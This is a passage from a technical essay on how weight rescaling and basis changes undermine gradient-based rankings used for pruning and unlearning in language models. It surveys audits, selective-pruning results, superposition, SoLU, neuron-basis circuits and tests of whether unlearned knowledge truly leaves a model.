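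Suppose one head has a = b = 1 and another has a = b = 4. Their scores are 1.41 and 2.83. Rescaling the first head by c = 3 raises its score to 3.02, above the second head's, without changing what the first head computes.

The theorem covers ordinary attention heads and SwiGLU units. When several query heads share a key head, it covers the shared groups instead. It also means that any set of k components can be made the top k. Kim carried out the construction on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, and exactly reversed the ranking of one layer's 12 heads using factors between 0.159 and 4.53. No prediction changed, and the output scores moved by less than 0.00001.

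### What the audits found

Kim then tested less carefully chosen rescalings. In each audit, Kim rescaled a trained model, checked that its outputs stayed the same up to rounding, and compared the decisions based on raw gradients before and after rescaling. The main set has 66 audits of attention layers in classifiers for GLUE, a collection of language tests. The scaling factors in a layer range from 0.125 to 10.

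In the median audit, only one of the three highest-ranked heads stayed in the top three after rescaling, an overlap of 1/3. Two random choices of three heads out of 12 also have a median overlap of 1/3, so this result alone cannot show that the ranking kept any information. A larger set of 324 DistilBERT audits suggests that it kept some. The mean overlap there was 0.512 with rescaling factors from 0.125 to 10 and 0.787 with factors from 0.5 to 2, compared with 0.25 for random choices.

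The audits also covered clipping, which private training uses to limit each example's influence by shortening gradients above a certain length. Across the 66 audits, rescaling changed whether the gradient was clipped for a median of 20.8% of examples, and for up to half of them.

Kim's audit of the SwiGLU units in TinyLlama is the most relevant to unlearning. Kim rescaled the ungated branch in three layers and compared the 128 units with the largest gradients, out of 5,632, before and after. The median overlap was 0.352, so about 45 of the 128 units stayed on the list. Random lists would share only about 2%, so the gradients carried some information that survived rescaling. But a method that deleted the listed units would still remove mostly different units from two sets of weights that compute the same function.

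Among the GLUE classifiers, the difference in accuracy was largest for ELECTRA, which Kim tested on sentiment classification. The experiment removed the 22 lowest-scoring of the model's 144 attention heads, ranked across all layers. The lists from the original and rescaled files shared 18 heads. Removing the heads on the original file's list left accuracy at 50.92%, near chance for two classes. Removing those on the rescaled file's list left it at 94.84%, close to the unpruned model's 95.18%. The original file's list included every head in the last layer, while the rescaled file's list spared two of them. The released weights gave the worse ranking here, so coming from those weights is not in itself a reason to trust a raw gradient ranking.

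Factors of up to ten are a stress test. In eight public checkpoints, factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 were enough to make the paired matrices equal in norm, and ordinary fine-tuning of DistilBERT hardly changed the imbalance. Factors between 0.5 and 2 are closer to natural variation but still go well beyond it. Their effect depended on the task. Removing the lowest-ranked heads from a RoBERTa model for recognising paraphrases gave accuracies 17.89 percentage points apart. On sentiment classification, the lists of lowest-ranked heads changed, but the accuracies stayed within one point of each other.

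An engineer with an unmodified checkpoint therefore faces less risk than the headline numbers suggest. The risk is higher if an earlier compression step rescaled the weights, as some compression methods do on purpose.

### Scores that restored agreement

Kim tested three main remedies. One replaces the gradient with a measurement, removing each head in turn and recording how much the model's outputs change. Another multiplies the norm of each weight block by the norm of its gradient, which cancels the scale and needs only the gradients already computed. The last keeps the raw gradient score but first rescales each pair of matrices A and B until their norms are equal. Multiplying B and dividing A by

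c = √(‖A‖ / ‖B‖)

achieves this, and every rescaled version of the pair ends up at the same balanced version.

Each of the three remedies selected the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 audits. Balancing also produced the same lists before and after rescaling in all 14 audits that ranked heads across an entire GLUE model, including the ELECTRA case.

Dividing squared gradients by diagonal Fisher values worked well in a smaller test on one layer, where the top three heads again agreed. However, engineers add a small constant λ to the Fisher value F to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant causes the same problem as ε in selective pruning. Rescaling by c turns g²/(F + λ) into g²/(F + c²λ).

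Neither the three main remedies nor Kim's fully invariant score for whole products makes it safe to choose individual value coordinates when a basis change mixes them.

### From pruning to unlearning

Kim's audits cover pruning and clipping, not knowledge removal. The algebra also applies to unlearning, because it holds for any loss that depends only on the model's outputs. So an unlearning method that ranks SwiGLU units by the raw gradient of the loss on a forget set can produce any ranking.

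A comparison with a retain set limits the damage. Let a_f and b_f be a unit's squared gradient norms on the forget set, and a_r and b_r those on the retain set. The squared ratio of the two scores is

(a_f c² + b_f/c²) / (a_r c² + b_r/c²)

This is a weighted average of a_f/a_r and b_f/b_r, so it lies between them. If these ratios are 4 and 9, the ratio of the scores stays between 2 and 3 whatever c is. Rescaling can never rank this unit below one whose ratio stays between 1 and 1.5, but it can reorder units whose ranges overlap.

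The sizes of the accuracy gaps do not carry over to unlearning. Pruning usually removes low-scoring components in the hope of changing nothing, whereas unlearning deliberately removes high-scoring ones. Kim's tests that remove the *highest*-ranked heads are closer to unlearning. With factors between 0.5 and 2, they gave accuracies 18.47 points apart on QNLI, a question-answering task in GLUE, and perplexities 18.27 apart in GPT-2-large, which has a perplexity of about 45 when intact. These gaps measure damage to general performance, and no audit shows whether two lists from equivalent files would remove the same fact.

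### Why a gradient step depends on the coordinates

Some methods, such as *SalUn* and *SIMU*, use the score only to decide which weights to train further. Even if the choice of neurons is sound, that training can still depend on the basis.

An example with two numbers shows why. Suppose a model multiplies its input by ab, and the loss has a slope of 1 with respect to this product. By the chain rule, the gradient for a is b and the gradient for b is a. With a = b = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes both numbers to 0.9 and the product to 0.81. The same function can also be stored as a = 10 and b = 0.1. The step then changes a to 9.99 and b to −0.9, so the product becomes about −8.99. The product changes much more in this case because the large a gives b a large gradient and also multiplies the resulting change in b.

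If a weight is made c times larger, an equivalent step should also be c times larger, but gradient descent makes it c times smaller. In the 66 audits, Kim estimated how much one gradient step would change the product of the paired matrices, and the estimate for the rescaled model was between 9.97 and 23.12 times the estimate for the original.

Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, so its step stays about the same size when the weights are rescaled, but it should scale with them. Even when Kim correctly converted Adam's running averages to the rescaled weights of one RoBERTa layer, the resulting change in the product was about 3.5 times as large as without rescaling and pointed in a different direction (cosine similarity 0.676).

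*SIMU*'s optimizer, Sophia, comes closer. It divides a running average of the gradient by a running average of the squared gradient. The numerator shrinks by a factor of c and the denominator by c², so the step grows by a factor of c, as it should. But Sophia also caps each step and sets a minimum for the denominator, and when either limit takes effect, the step no longer grows by c. All these calculations concern rescaling, and a diagonal average of squared gradients doesn't correct for a change of basis that mixes coordinates.

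### Testing whether selected neurons matter

A score that is unchanged by rescaling can still pick the wrong units, so it also needs a test of what those units do. *SIMU* mainly compares its method with the same unlearning method without a neuron mask. On a benchmark of fictitious authors, the mask raised LLaMA2-7B's exact matches on retained questions from 72.25% to 78.00%, but it also raised matches on forgotten questions from 10.25% to 20%. Training fewer weights might produce the same trade-off even with randomly chosen neurons. A control with the same number of random neurons in each layer would test whether the score's choice of neurons matters.

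Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, use a control of this kind. They score the rows of the attention and feed-forward matrices, where each row produces one output coordinate, and set selected rows to zero without retraining. They first test whether a score can find unneeded rows. If the score is good, removing its lowest-ranked rows should do little harm, and removing its highest-ranked rows should do a great deal.

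Mean absolute activation failed this test on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Its ranking was highly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.994 between the rankings from 8 and 128 text samples, but removing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows raised perplexity to 139,874. Integrated gradients, which accumulate gradients along a path much as *SIMU* does, gave a perplexity of 97.8, although their ranking was less stable (0.965). Combining integrated gradients with LRP, a method that passes credit backwards through the layers, gave 66.1.

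This result is not evidence against selective pruning, which compares two datasets. Eswar and colleagues rank rows from seven kinds of matrix together by raw activation, although the activations have quite different scales. Rescaling could move many of these rows up or down the ranking, and this dependence on scale may explain some of the failure. The result shows that getting the same ranking from new samples is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

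In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues compared harmful prompts with matched harmless ones to find rows that promote compliance, then removed those rows to make the model refuse. For hateful prompts, removing the rows that LRP selected gave a refusal rate of 0.814, while removing equal numbers of random rows from the same layers gave 0.274 on average. For medical prompts, the rates were 0.768 and 0.003. The effect therefore depended on which rows were removed, not just on their layers. Removing the rows that mean activation selected lowered refusal of hateful prompts from 0.488 to 0.124, the opposite of the intended effect.

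Attribution-based edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 0.22 to 0.34 and raised the refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88. The medical edit removed 10% of all rows and destroyed much of the model's general ability. Installing refusal also differs from removing knowledge, since a model that refuses to answer may still contain the answer.

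Edits guided by LRP and by integrated gradients both installed refusal, although the two methods' top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3% to 6%. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient and that neither set is *the* mechanism. Counting rows may exaggerate the difference, however. In LLaMA's gated blocks, setting a unit's row of either W_gate or W_up to zero silences the unit, so two lists could have no row in common and still delete exactly the same units. About 78% of LRP's selected rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B belong to these two matrices, so counting units or comparing the edited models' outputs would measure agreement better.

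Kim similarly warns that making a score invariant to rescaling does not guarantee a useful selection. Kim removed 28 low-ranked heads from the RoBERTa paraphrase model in four rounds. When the heads were ranked by raw gradients, the two equivalent files ended with accuracies of 89.22% and 89.95%. Balancing made the two runs agree, but at 88.24%. The difference is only four to seven of the 408 test examples, which is too small to show that balancing made the choice worse, but there is no sign of an improvement either. A score can even be invariant without using any data. For example, the norm of a ReLU unit's incoming weights times the norm of its outgoing weights is the same after every rescaling, and it would choose the same units for any forget set.

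## Whether the trained basis separates knowledge better than another basis

A score can rank units reliably and still fail to isolate a skill, because the stored axes may not separate skills. Deleting single coordinates could work well in a layer that allows any basis, if training has put different skills on different axes, and badly behind an activation function, if training has spread each skill over many units. Only experiments can settle how well the stored axes separate skills, and the most informative would rotate the activations at one place in a model and compare the rotated axes with the stored ones. Researchers have done this in image models, but most of the evidence from language models compares different places in the network.

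### How selective the pruning is

Pochinkov and Schoots measure selectivity after each of 50 pruning steps by subtracting the drop in next-token accuracy on general text from the drop on code. They report the largest of the 50 differences.

| Model | Feed-forward units | Value coordinates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | 31.2 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | 10.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | −0.4 |
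| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.8 |

Feed-forward units were more selective in three of the four models. The paper's text describes them as marginally better in Pythia, the fourth model, but its table shows the opposite.

The largest gap makes the method look better than it would be in use, because a user with a limit on collateral damage would often have to stop before reaching it. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, reducing accuracy on code by around 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. With the loss on general text limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by around 35%.

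Random deletions can reduce performance on code and general text by different amounts, so part of the gap may not come from choosing the right units. When Pochinkov and Schoots reversed the task, forgetting general text and keeping code, the best result from random pruning changed, and some of the attention methods did worse than random. The gap also depends on which skills the user wants to separate, since Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text.

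Deleting a value coordinate has no basis-independent meaning, but value coordinates still gave gaps of 28 to 47 points. In another task, pruning 6.5% of them in GPT-2 Large lowered the share of toxic comments it generated from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. An edit that depends on the basis can therefore work, as the engineer with one checkpoint argued, but these results don't show that the stored basis worked better than another would have.

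The worst failure came from deleting feed-forward units, an operation that is usually well defined. In Llama 2 7B, the first pruning step removed 0.5% of the feed-forward units and 0.5% of the value coordinates. This eliminated toxic comments and lowered MMLU accuracy only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second step of the same size, accuracy fell to 0% and perplexity rose above 100,000. Pruning value coordinates alone did not cause this collapse. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second step deleted a few units with very large activations, which interact with the normalisation layers.

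### Dropout as an explanation

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of values to zero at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa were trained with 10% dropout, and Pythia with none. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make units more redundant and skills harder to separate, but Pythia was the least separable model. They now suggest that dropout makes units more specialised, and that applying it to value coordinates during training could have the same effect on them.

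The suggestion is plausible because dropout zeroes single coordinates at random, which is a different operation after a rotation. Dropout, like Adam, therefore treats the stored axes differently from others, and could privilege a basis through training even where the architecture allows any basis. But it can do so directly only for the values it masks. Many transformers apply dropout to the output of a feed-forward block, which masks residual coordinates and not the hidden units. The explanation would be weaker for those models.

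The figures in the table only partly support the explanation. Feed-forward units are 31.2 points more selective than value coordinates in OPT but 0.4 points less selective in Pythia, a difference of 31.6 points between the models. OPT's feed-forward units being more selective than Pythia's accounts for 13.4 of those points. The other 18.2 come from OPT's value coordinates being less selective than Pythia's, which dropout in the feed-forward layers does not obviously explain.

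A second set of results fits better. It counts a prediction as correct if the true token is among the model's ten most likely, and it ignores the 50 most common tokens. These are the largest gaps within 20 pruning steps:

| Target | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | 65.6 | 65.6 | 38.7 |
| Value coordinates | 37.6 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| Whole attention heads | 15.1 | 15.1 | 18.9 |

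On this measure, value coordinates are about equally selective in all three models, and only the feed-forward units differ. However, OPT and Galactica have identical figures in two of the three rows, which may be a copying error.

The models also differ in more than dropout and the activation function. Galactica has no bias terms, and RoBERTa fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. A clean test would train the same model with and without dropout. The comparison still shows that an activation function alone is not enough to make feed-forward units the more selective target, because Pythia has one and its two kinds of unit performed about equally.

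Removing whole heads was much less selective than removing value coordinates, although a head is the better-defined target. Pochinkov and Schoots scored each head by the mean or median importance of its units. A head with a few coordinates specialised for code and many general ones would therefore get a middling score, and deleting it would remove both kinds.

### Rewriting each head by singular value decomposition

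Pochinkov and Schoots recognised that nothing might push features onto the value coordinates, because no activation function acts on them. In an appendix, they tried a different basis for each head, using singular value decomposition (SVD). The procedure has five steps:

1. Multiply the output and value matrices to get M = W_O W_V.
2. Factor M as USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and the diagonal matrix S holds the singular values.
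3. Discard the directions whose singular value is zero. M is as wide as the residual stream, but its rank cannot exceed the number of value coordinates.
4. Set the new value matrix to √S Vᵀ and the new output matrix to U√S, so that their product is M again.
5. Convert the value bias so that it adds the same vector to the head's output as before.

If both original matrices have full rank, this is an ordinary change of value basis, with G = S^(−1/2) Uᵀ W_O. The function should stay the same, and it did. OPT's accuracy on code changed from 70.457% to 70.456%, and its loss was the same to three decimal places. The one odd figure is Galactica's accuracy on general text, listed as rising from 48.846% to 49.867%. This is probably a misprint, because the corresponding loss changed by only 0.001.

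Pochinkov and Schoots report that selective pruning worked no better in the new basis, and possibly slightly worse, but they give no pruning figures.

This result gives the stored basis some support, since SVD, an obvious alternative, did no better. But we would also expect the two bases to perform equally if neither had anything to do with code. SVD sorts directions by how strongly the head amplifies them, without using any data, so a strongly amplified direction might carry information about code, general text or both. The result also provides little evidence about directions that an engineer chooses by comparing the forget and retain sets, because SVD makes no such comparison.

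There is a more useful consequence, which the paper does not draw. M is the same in every value basis, so if its singular values all differ, its singular directions are also the same, apart from a joint change of sign. Deleting SVD coordinate k subtracts

s_k u_k v_kᵀ

from M in every one of these files, where s_k is the singular value and u_k and v_k are the output and input directions. The coordinate's mean absolute activation is the same as well, so its selection score does not change. Running selective pruning on SVD coordinates is therefore equivariant under every change of value basis, and running it on the stored coordinates is not. If the two are about equally selective, an engineer can remove this ambiguity at little cost.

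The singular directions would still depend partly on how the weight file stores the network. Rotating the residual stream causes no problem, because the singular directions rotate with it. But moving a normalisation gain into W_V stretches the input directions unevenly and generally changes the SVD, so the engineer would have to choose a convention for storing the gains.

### What a random rotation would add

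SVD is only one alternative basis, and it may separate knowledge unusually well or badly. A random rotation would be a more neutral comparison. The engineer would rewrite each value head in a randomly rotated basis, check that the outputs stay the same, and then run selective pruning on both versions with the same text and number of steps. Repeating this with several random rotations would show how much the gap varies by chance. Pochinkov and Schoots report no such control.

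A short calculation, which does not come from a paper, indicates what to expect. As before, let S_f be the average of zzᵀ over the forget set, where z now holds a head's d value coordinates. After a rotation, one coordinate reads the activation along a random unit vector q, and its mean square is

qᵀ S_f q

The average of this value over all choices of q is the sum of the diagonal entries of S_f divided by d, which is the same for every coordinate. How far individual coordinates deviate from this average depends on how many directions the activations use. In a head with 64 coordinates whose activations are spread evenly over 16 directions, the typical deviation is about 30%. The same holds for the retain set. Rotation should therefore make the scores within a head more alike, so the method would mainly choose between heads.

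If the stored file gave clearly larger gaps than the rotated files, that would mean training had aligned skills with the stored axes to some extent. If the gaps were about the same, the stored axes would have no advantage for this purpose, and the method's success would come from something that rotation doesn't change, such as differences between heads.

The published figures weakly favour the stored axes, because pruning value coordinates was about twice as selective as pruning whole heads. Differences between coordinates within a head may explain this. But deleting coordinates can also remove a head gradually, in any basis, so finer control could explain the advantage equally well.

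### Rotated units in image models

The argument about rotating units behind an activation function predates the one about unlearning. In 2013, after finding that many different projections of a layer's activations seemed to have a coherent meaning, Szegedy and colleagues claimed that, for interpretability, there is "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. If that were generally true, finding a meaningful unit would not show that the trained basis is special.

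In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the claim on AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise scenes. They examined the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, using images in which people had marked the regions showing each concept (an object, part, material, texture or colour). For each unit, they took the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and divided the area of their overlap with a concept's regions by the total area covered by the two. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04, and the layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector.

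Applying a random rotation to the layer's activations reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation grew. The rotated activations contain the same information, because the next layer can undo the rotation. The loss of interpretable units must therefore come from the change of axes.

This is strong evidence against the 2013 claim for that layer, but the threshold for counting a unit as a detector is low. A unit with 4% overlap could still respond mostly to other things. The experiment shows that the trained axes match human concepts far better than random ones do. It doesn't show that each unit holds a single concept, and it involves no deletion.

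Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test to find out whether the activation function is responsible. In an ordinary ResNet-50, ReLU acts on the output of each residual block, and rotating this output lowered the number of interpretable units. In a version trained without that ReLU, rotation no longer lowered the number. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there, rotation raised it. Both networks without the activation function had far fewer interpretable units in any basis than the ordinary ResNet-50.

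The comparison between the two ResNets is close to the control needed for value coordinates. It rotates activations that have no activation function applied to them and finds no advantage for the stored axes. But it tests residual outputs in image classifiers, not attention heads in language models. The measure also depends on concepts that people have labelled, so it could miss an alignment with something else. The result suggests by analogy that a random rotation would do little harm to the pruning of value coordinates, but this would need to be tested directly.

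Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether separate training runs arrive at the same units. They joined the early layers of one small image classifier to the later layers of another with the same design but a different random seed. When the connection could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. An unrestricted linear map with a constant term nearly preserved the original accuracy. So much of what the two runs learned seems to match unit by unit, but some of it matches only after units are mixed.

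### Why one unit can hold several concepts

An activation function makes features more likely to align with individual units, but there may be too many features for each to have its own unit. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have units because features share units. This works if features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them occur in any one input.

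A layer with four units can store six concepts this way. Give each concept a different pair of units, and let the concept set both units in its pair to 1 and the others to 0. A unit in the next layer can detect the concept stored on units 1 and 2 by computing

ReLU(a_1 + a_2 − 1)

This equals 1 when that concept is present and 0 for any other single concept, because no other concept activates both units. The scheme fails when certain concepts occur together. For example, if one concept activates units 1 and 2 and another activates units 3 and 4, all four units are on and all six detectors respond. This matters little if such combinations are rare.

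If the engineer deletes unit 1 to remove the concept on units 1 and 2, this also disables the detectors for the pairs 1 and 3, and 1 and 4. The deletion is well defined in the function-level sense, but it removes three concepts instead of one.

Removing a direction would still change at least one of the other five concepts. To leave all five unchanged, the readout v would have to be zero on each of their activation vectors. Those vectors span the whole four-dimensional space, so v itself would have to be zero, and the edit would do nothing. Superposition is therefore a problem for any linear edit of the shared activations, in any basis. The engineer could instead delete the concept's detector in the next layer, if the detector has a unit to itself.

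Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, give the example of a unit that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Such units seemed especially common in language models, so they designed an activation function, SoLU, to discourage them:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The multiplication is coordinate by coordinate. A feature that strongly activates a single unit lies along one axis and passes through almost unchanged. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays close to (4, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread over several units loses most of its strength, as when (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

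In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of the units in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. The improvement was smaller in the largest models. At first, SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU restored the performance, but Elhage and colleagues believe it did so partly by enlarging the weak, spread-out activations again. Some features may therefore have become easier to find and others harder.

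Even if a larger share of units is readable, the knowledge to be unlearned may not be in them. The result also suggests that how well units match concepts depends on the network's design, and that improving the match may lower performance.

Gao and colleagues later pursued the same aim in *Weight Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) by training models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the models to isolate the part responsible for a narrow task, and this part often contained neurons and residual coordinates that correspond to natural concepts. A replication, *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the isolated parts do not reflect how the full model does the task. If so, deleting them might not remove the mechanism that the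 full model uses.

There is also direct evidence from ordinary models that single neurons have several roles. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the weights of a feed-forward neuron into several "vocabulary channels" without using text data. Removing one channel changed the neuron's activation on particular examples and preserved it on others. Deleting the whole neuron would have removed all of its channels, a concern that Hou and colleagues' mask also responds to.

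### Small circuits of feed-forward units

The best recent case for the trained basis in language models comes from research on circuits, the sets of internal parts that produce a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that feed-forward units are too entangled to be useful for studying circuits. Many researchers had made that assumption and used the features of sparse autoencoders instead.

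Their main test is subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". They score every unit by its effect on this preference, keep the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. A good circuit preserves the preference by itself. Setting only the circuit's units to their averages should also destroy the preference, which resembles unlearning.

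Circuits made of feed-forward units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output, which have no activation function. With an improved scoring method, about 200 feed-forward units met both conditions almost perfectly, and circuits made of these units were about as small as those made of autoencoder features. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar.

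Arora and colleagues suggest that feed-forward units do better because the activation function privileges their basis. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because it compares the units with the block's output, which is a different set of values rather than the same values in another basis. For instance, the highest-scoring output coordinates are concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring units are spread through the model. Rotating the activations of the feed-forward units and building circuits from the rotated coordinates would test the explanation directly.

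Comparing circuits by the number of units also has a weakness, because different bases can divide the same model into different numbers of parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares Gemma-2-2B's 239,616 feed-forward units with 425,984 autoencoder features, of which only about 10,700 to 31,100 receive a nonzero score on any one example.

For unlearning, the more serious gap is that Arora and colleagues do not measure what else the model loses when the 200 units stop varying. Their descriptions of single units suggest that it would lose something. One unit in the circuit responds negatively to plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, to plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. These uses are related, but deleting the unit could not remove only the English one.

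In a second test, which comes closer to factual knowledge, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. This requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 units with high scores on this question, selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they weakened the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states instead.

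One unit in layer 23 had a consistent role across a set of 50 such questions. In most cases, rescaling its activation changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that a single trained unit can have a recognisable function. But that function is a step in many answers, so deleting the unit to remove the model's knowledge of Texas's capital would probably damage its answers for other states too.

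### Whether the knowledge leaves the model

A large drop in performance on the forget set does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Muizz and colleagues tested *UnAct*, their unlearning method for image classifiers, on ResNet-18. It reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and kept accuracy on the other classes within 1.15 percentage points of a retrained model. But none of the methods they tested, including *UnAct*, removed the class from the features that the final layer takes as input. Just masking the class's output score came as close to the retrained model as any of the methods did.

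A new final layer could therefore recover the class from features that the edit left in place. Output accuracy, such as the gap between accuracy on code and on general text, cannot distinguish this outcome from real removal.

Further training can also test whether pruning removed a skill. If a pruned model regains the skill after a little fine-tuning, much of what it needed was still there. Pochinkov and Schoots name this test as a way to measure how fundamentally a behaviour has been removed, but they did not run it because of the cost of retraining language models. Their repeated scoring does not detect units that take over the skill after pruning ends.

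Any comparison between bases should include the same fine-tuning test. If pruning in the stored basis produced a larger gap than pruning in a rotated one, but fine-tuning on related text closed both gaps equally fast, the stored axes would be better for suppressing the skill but no better for removing it.
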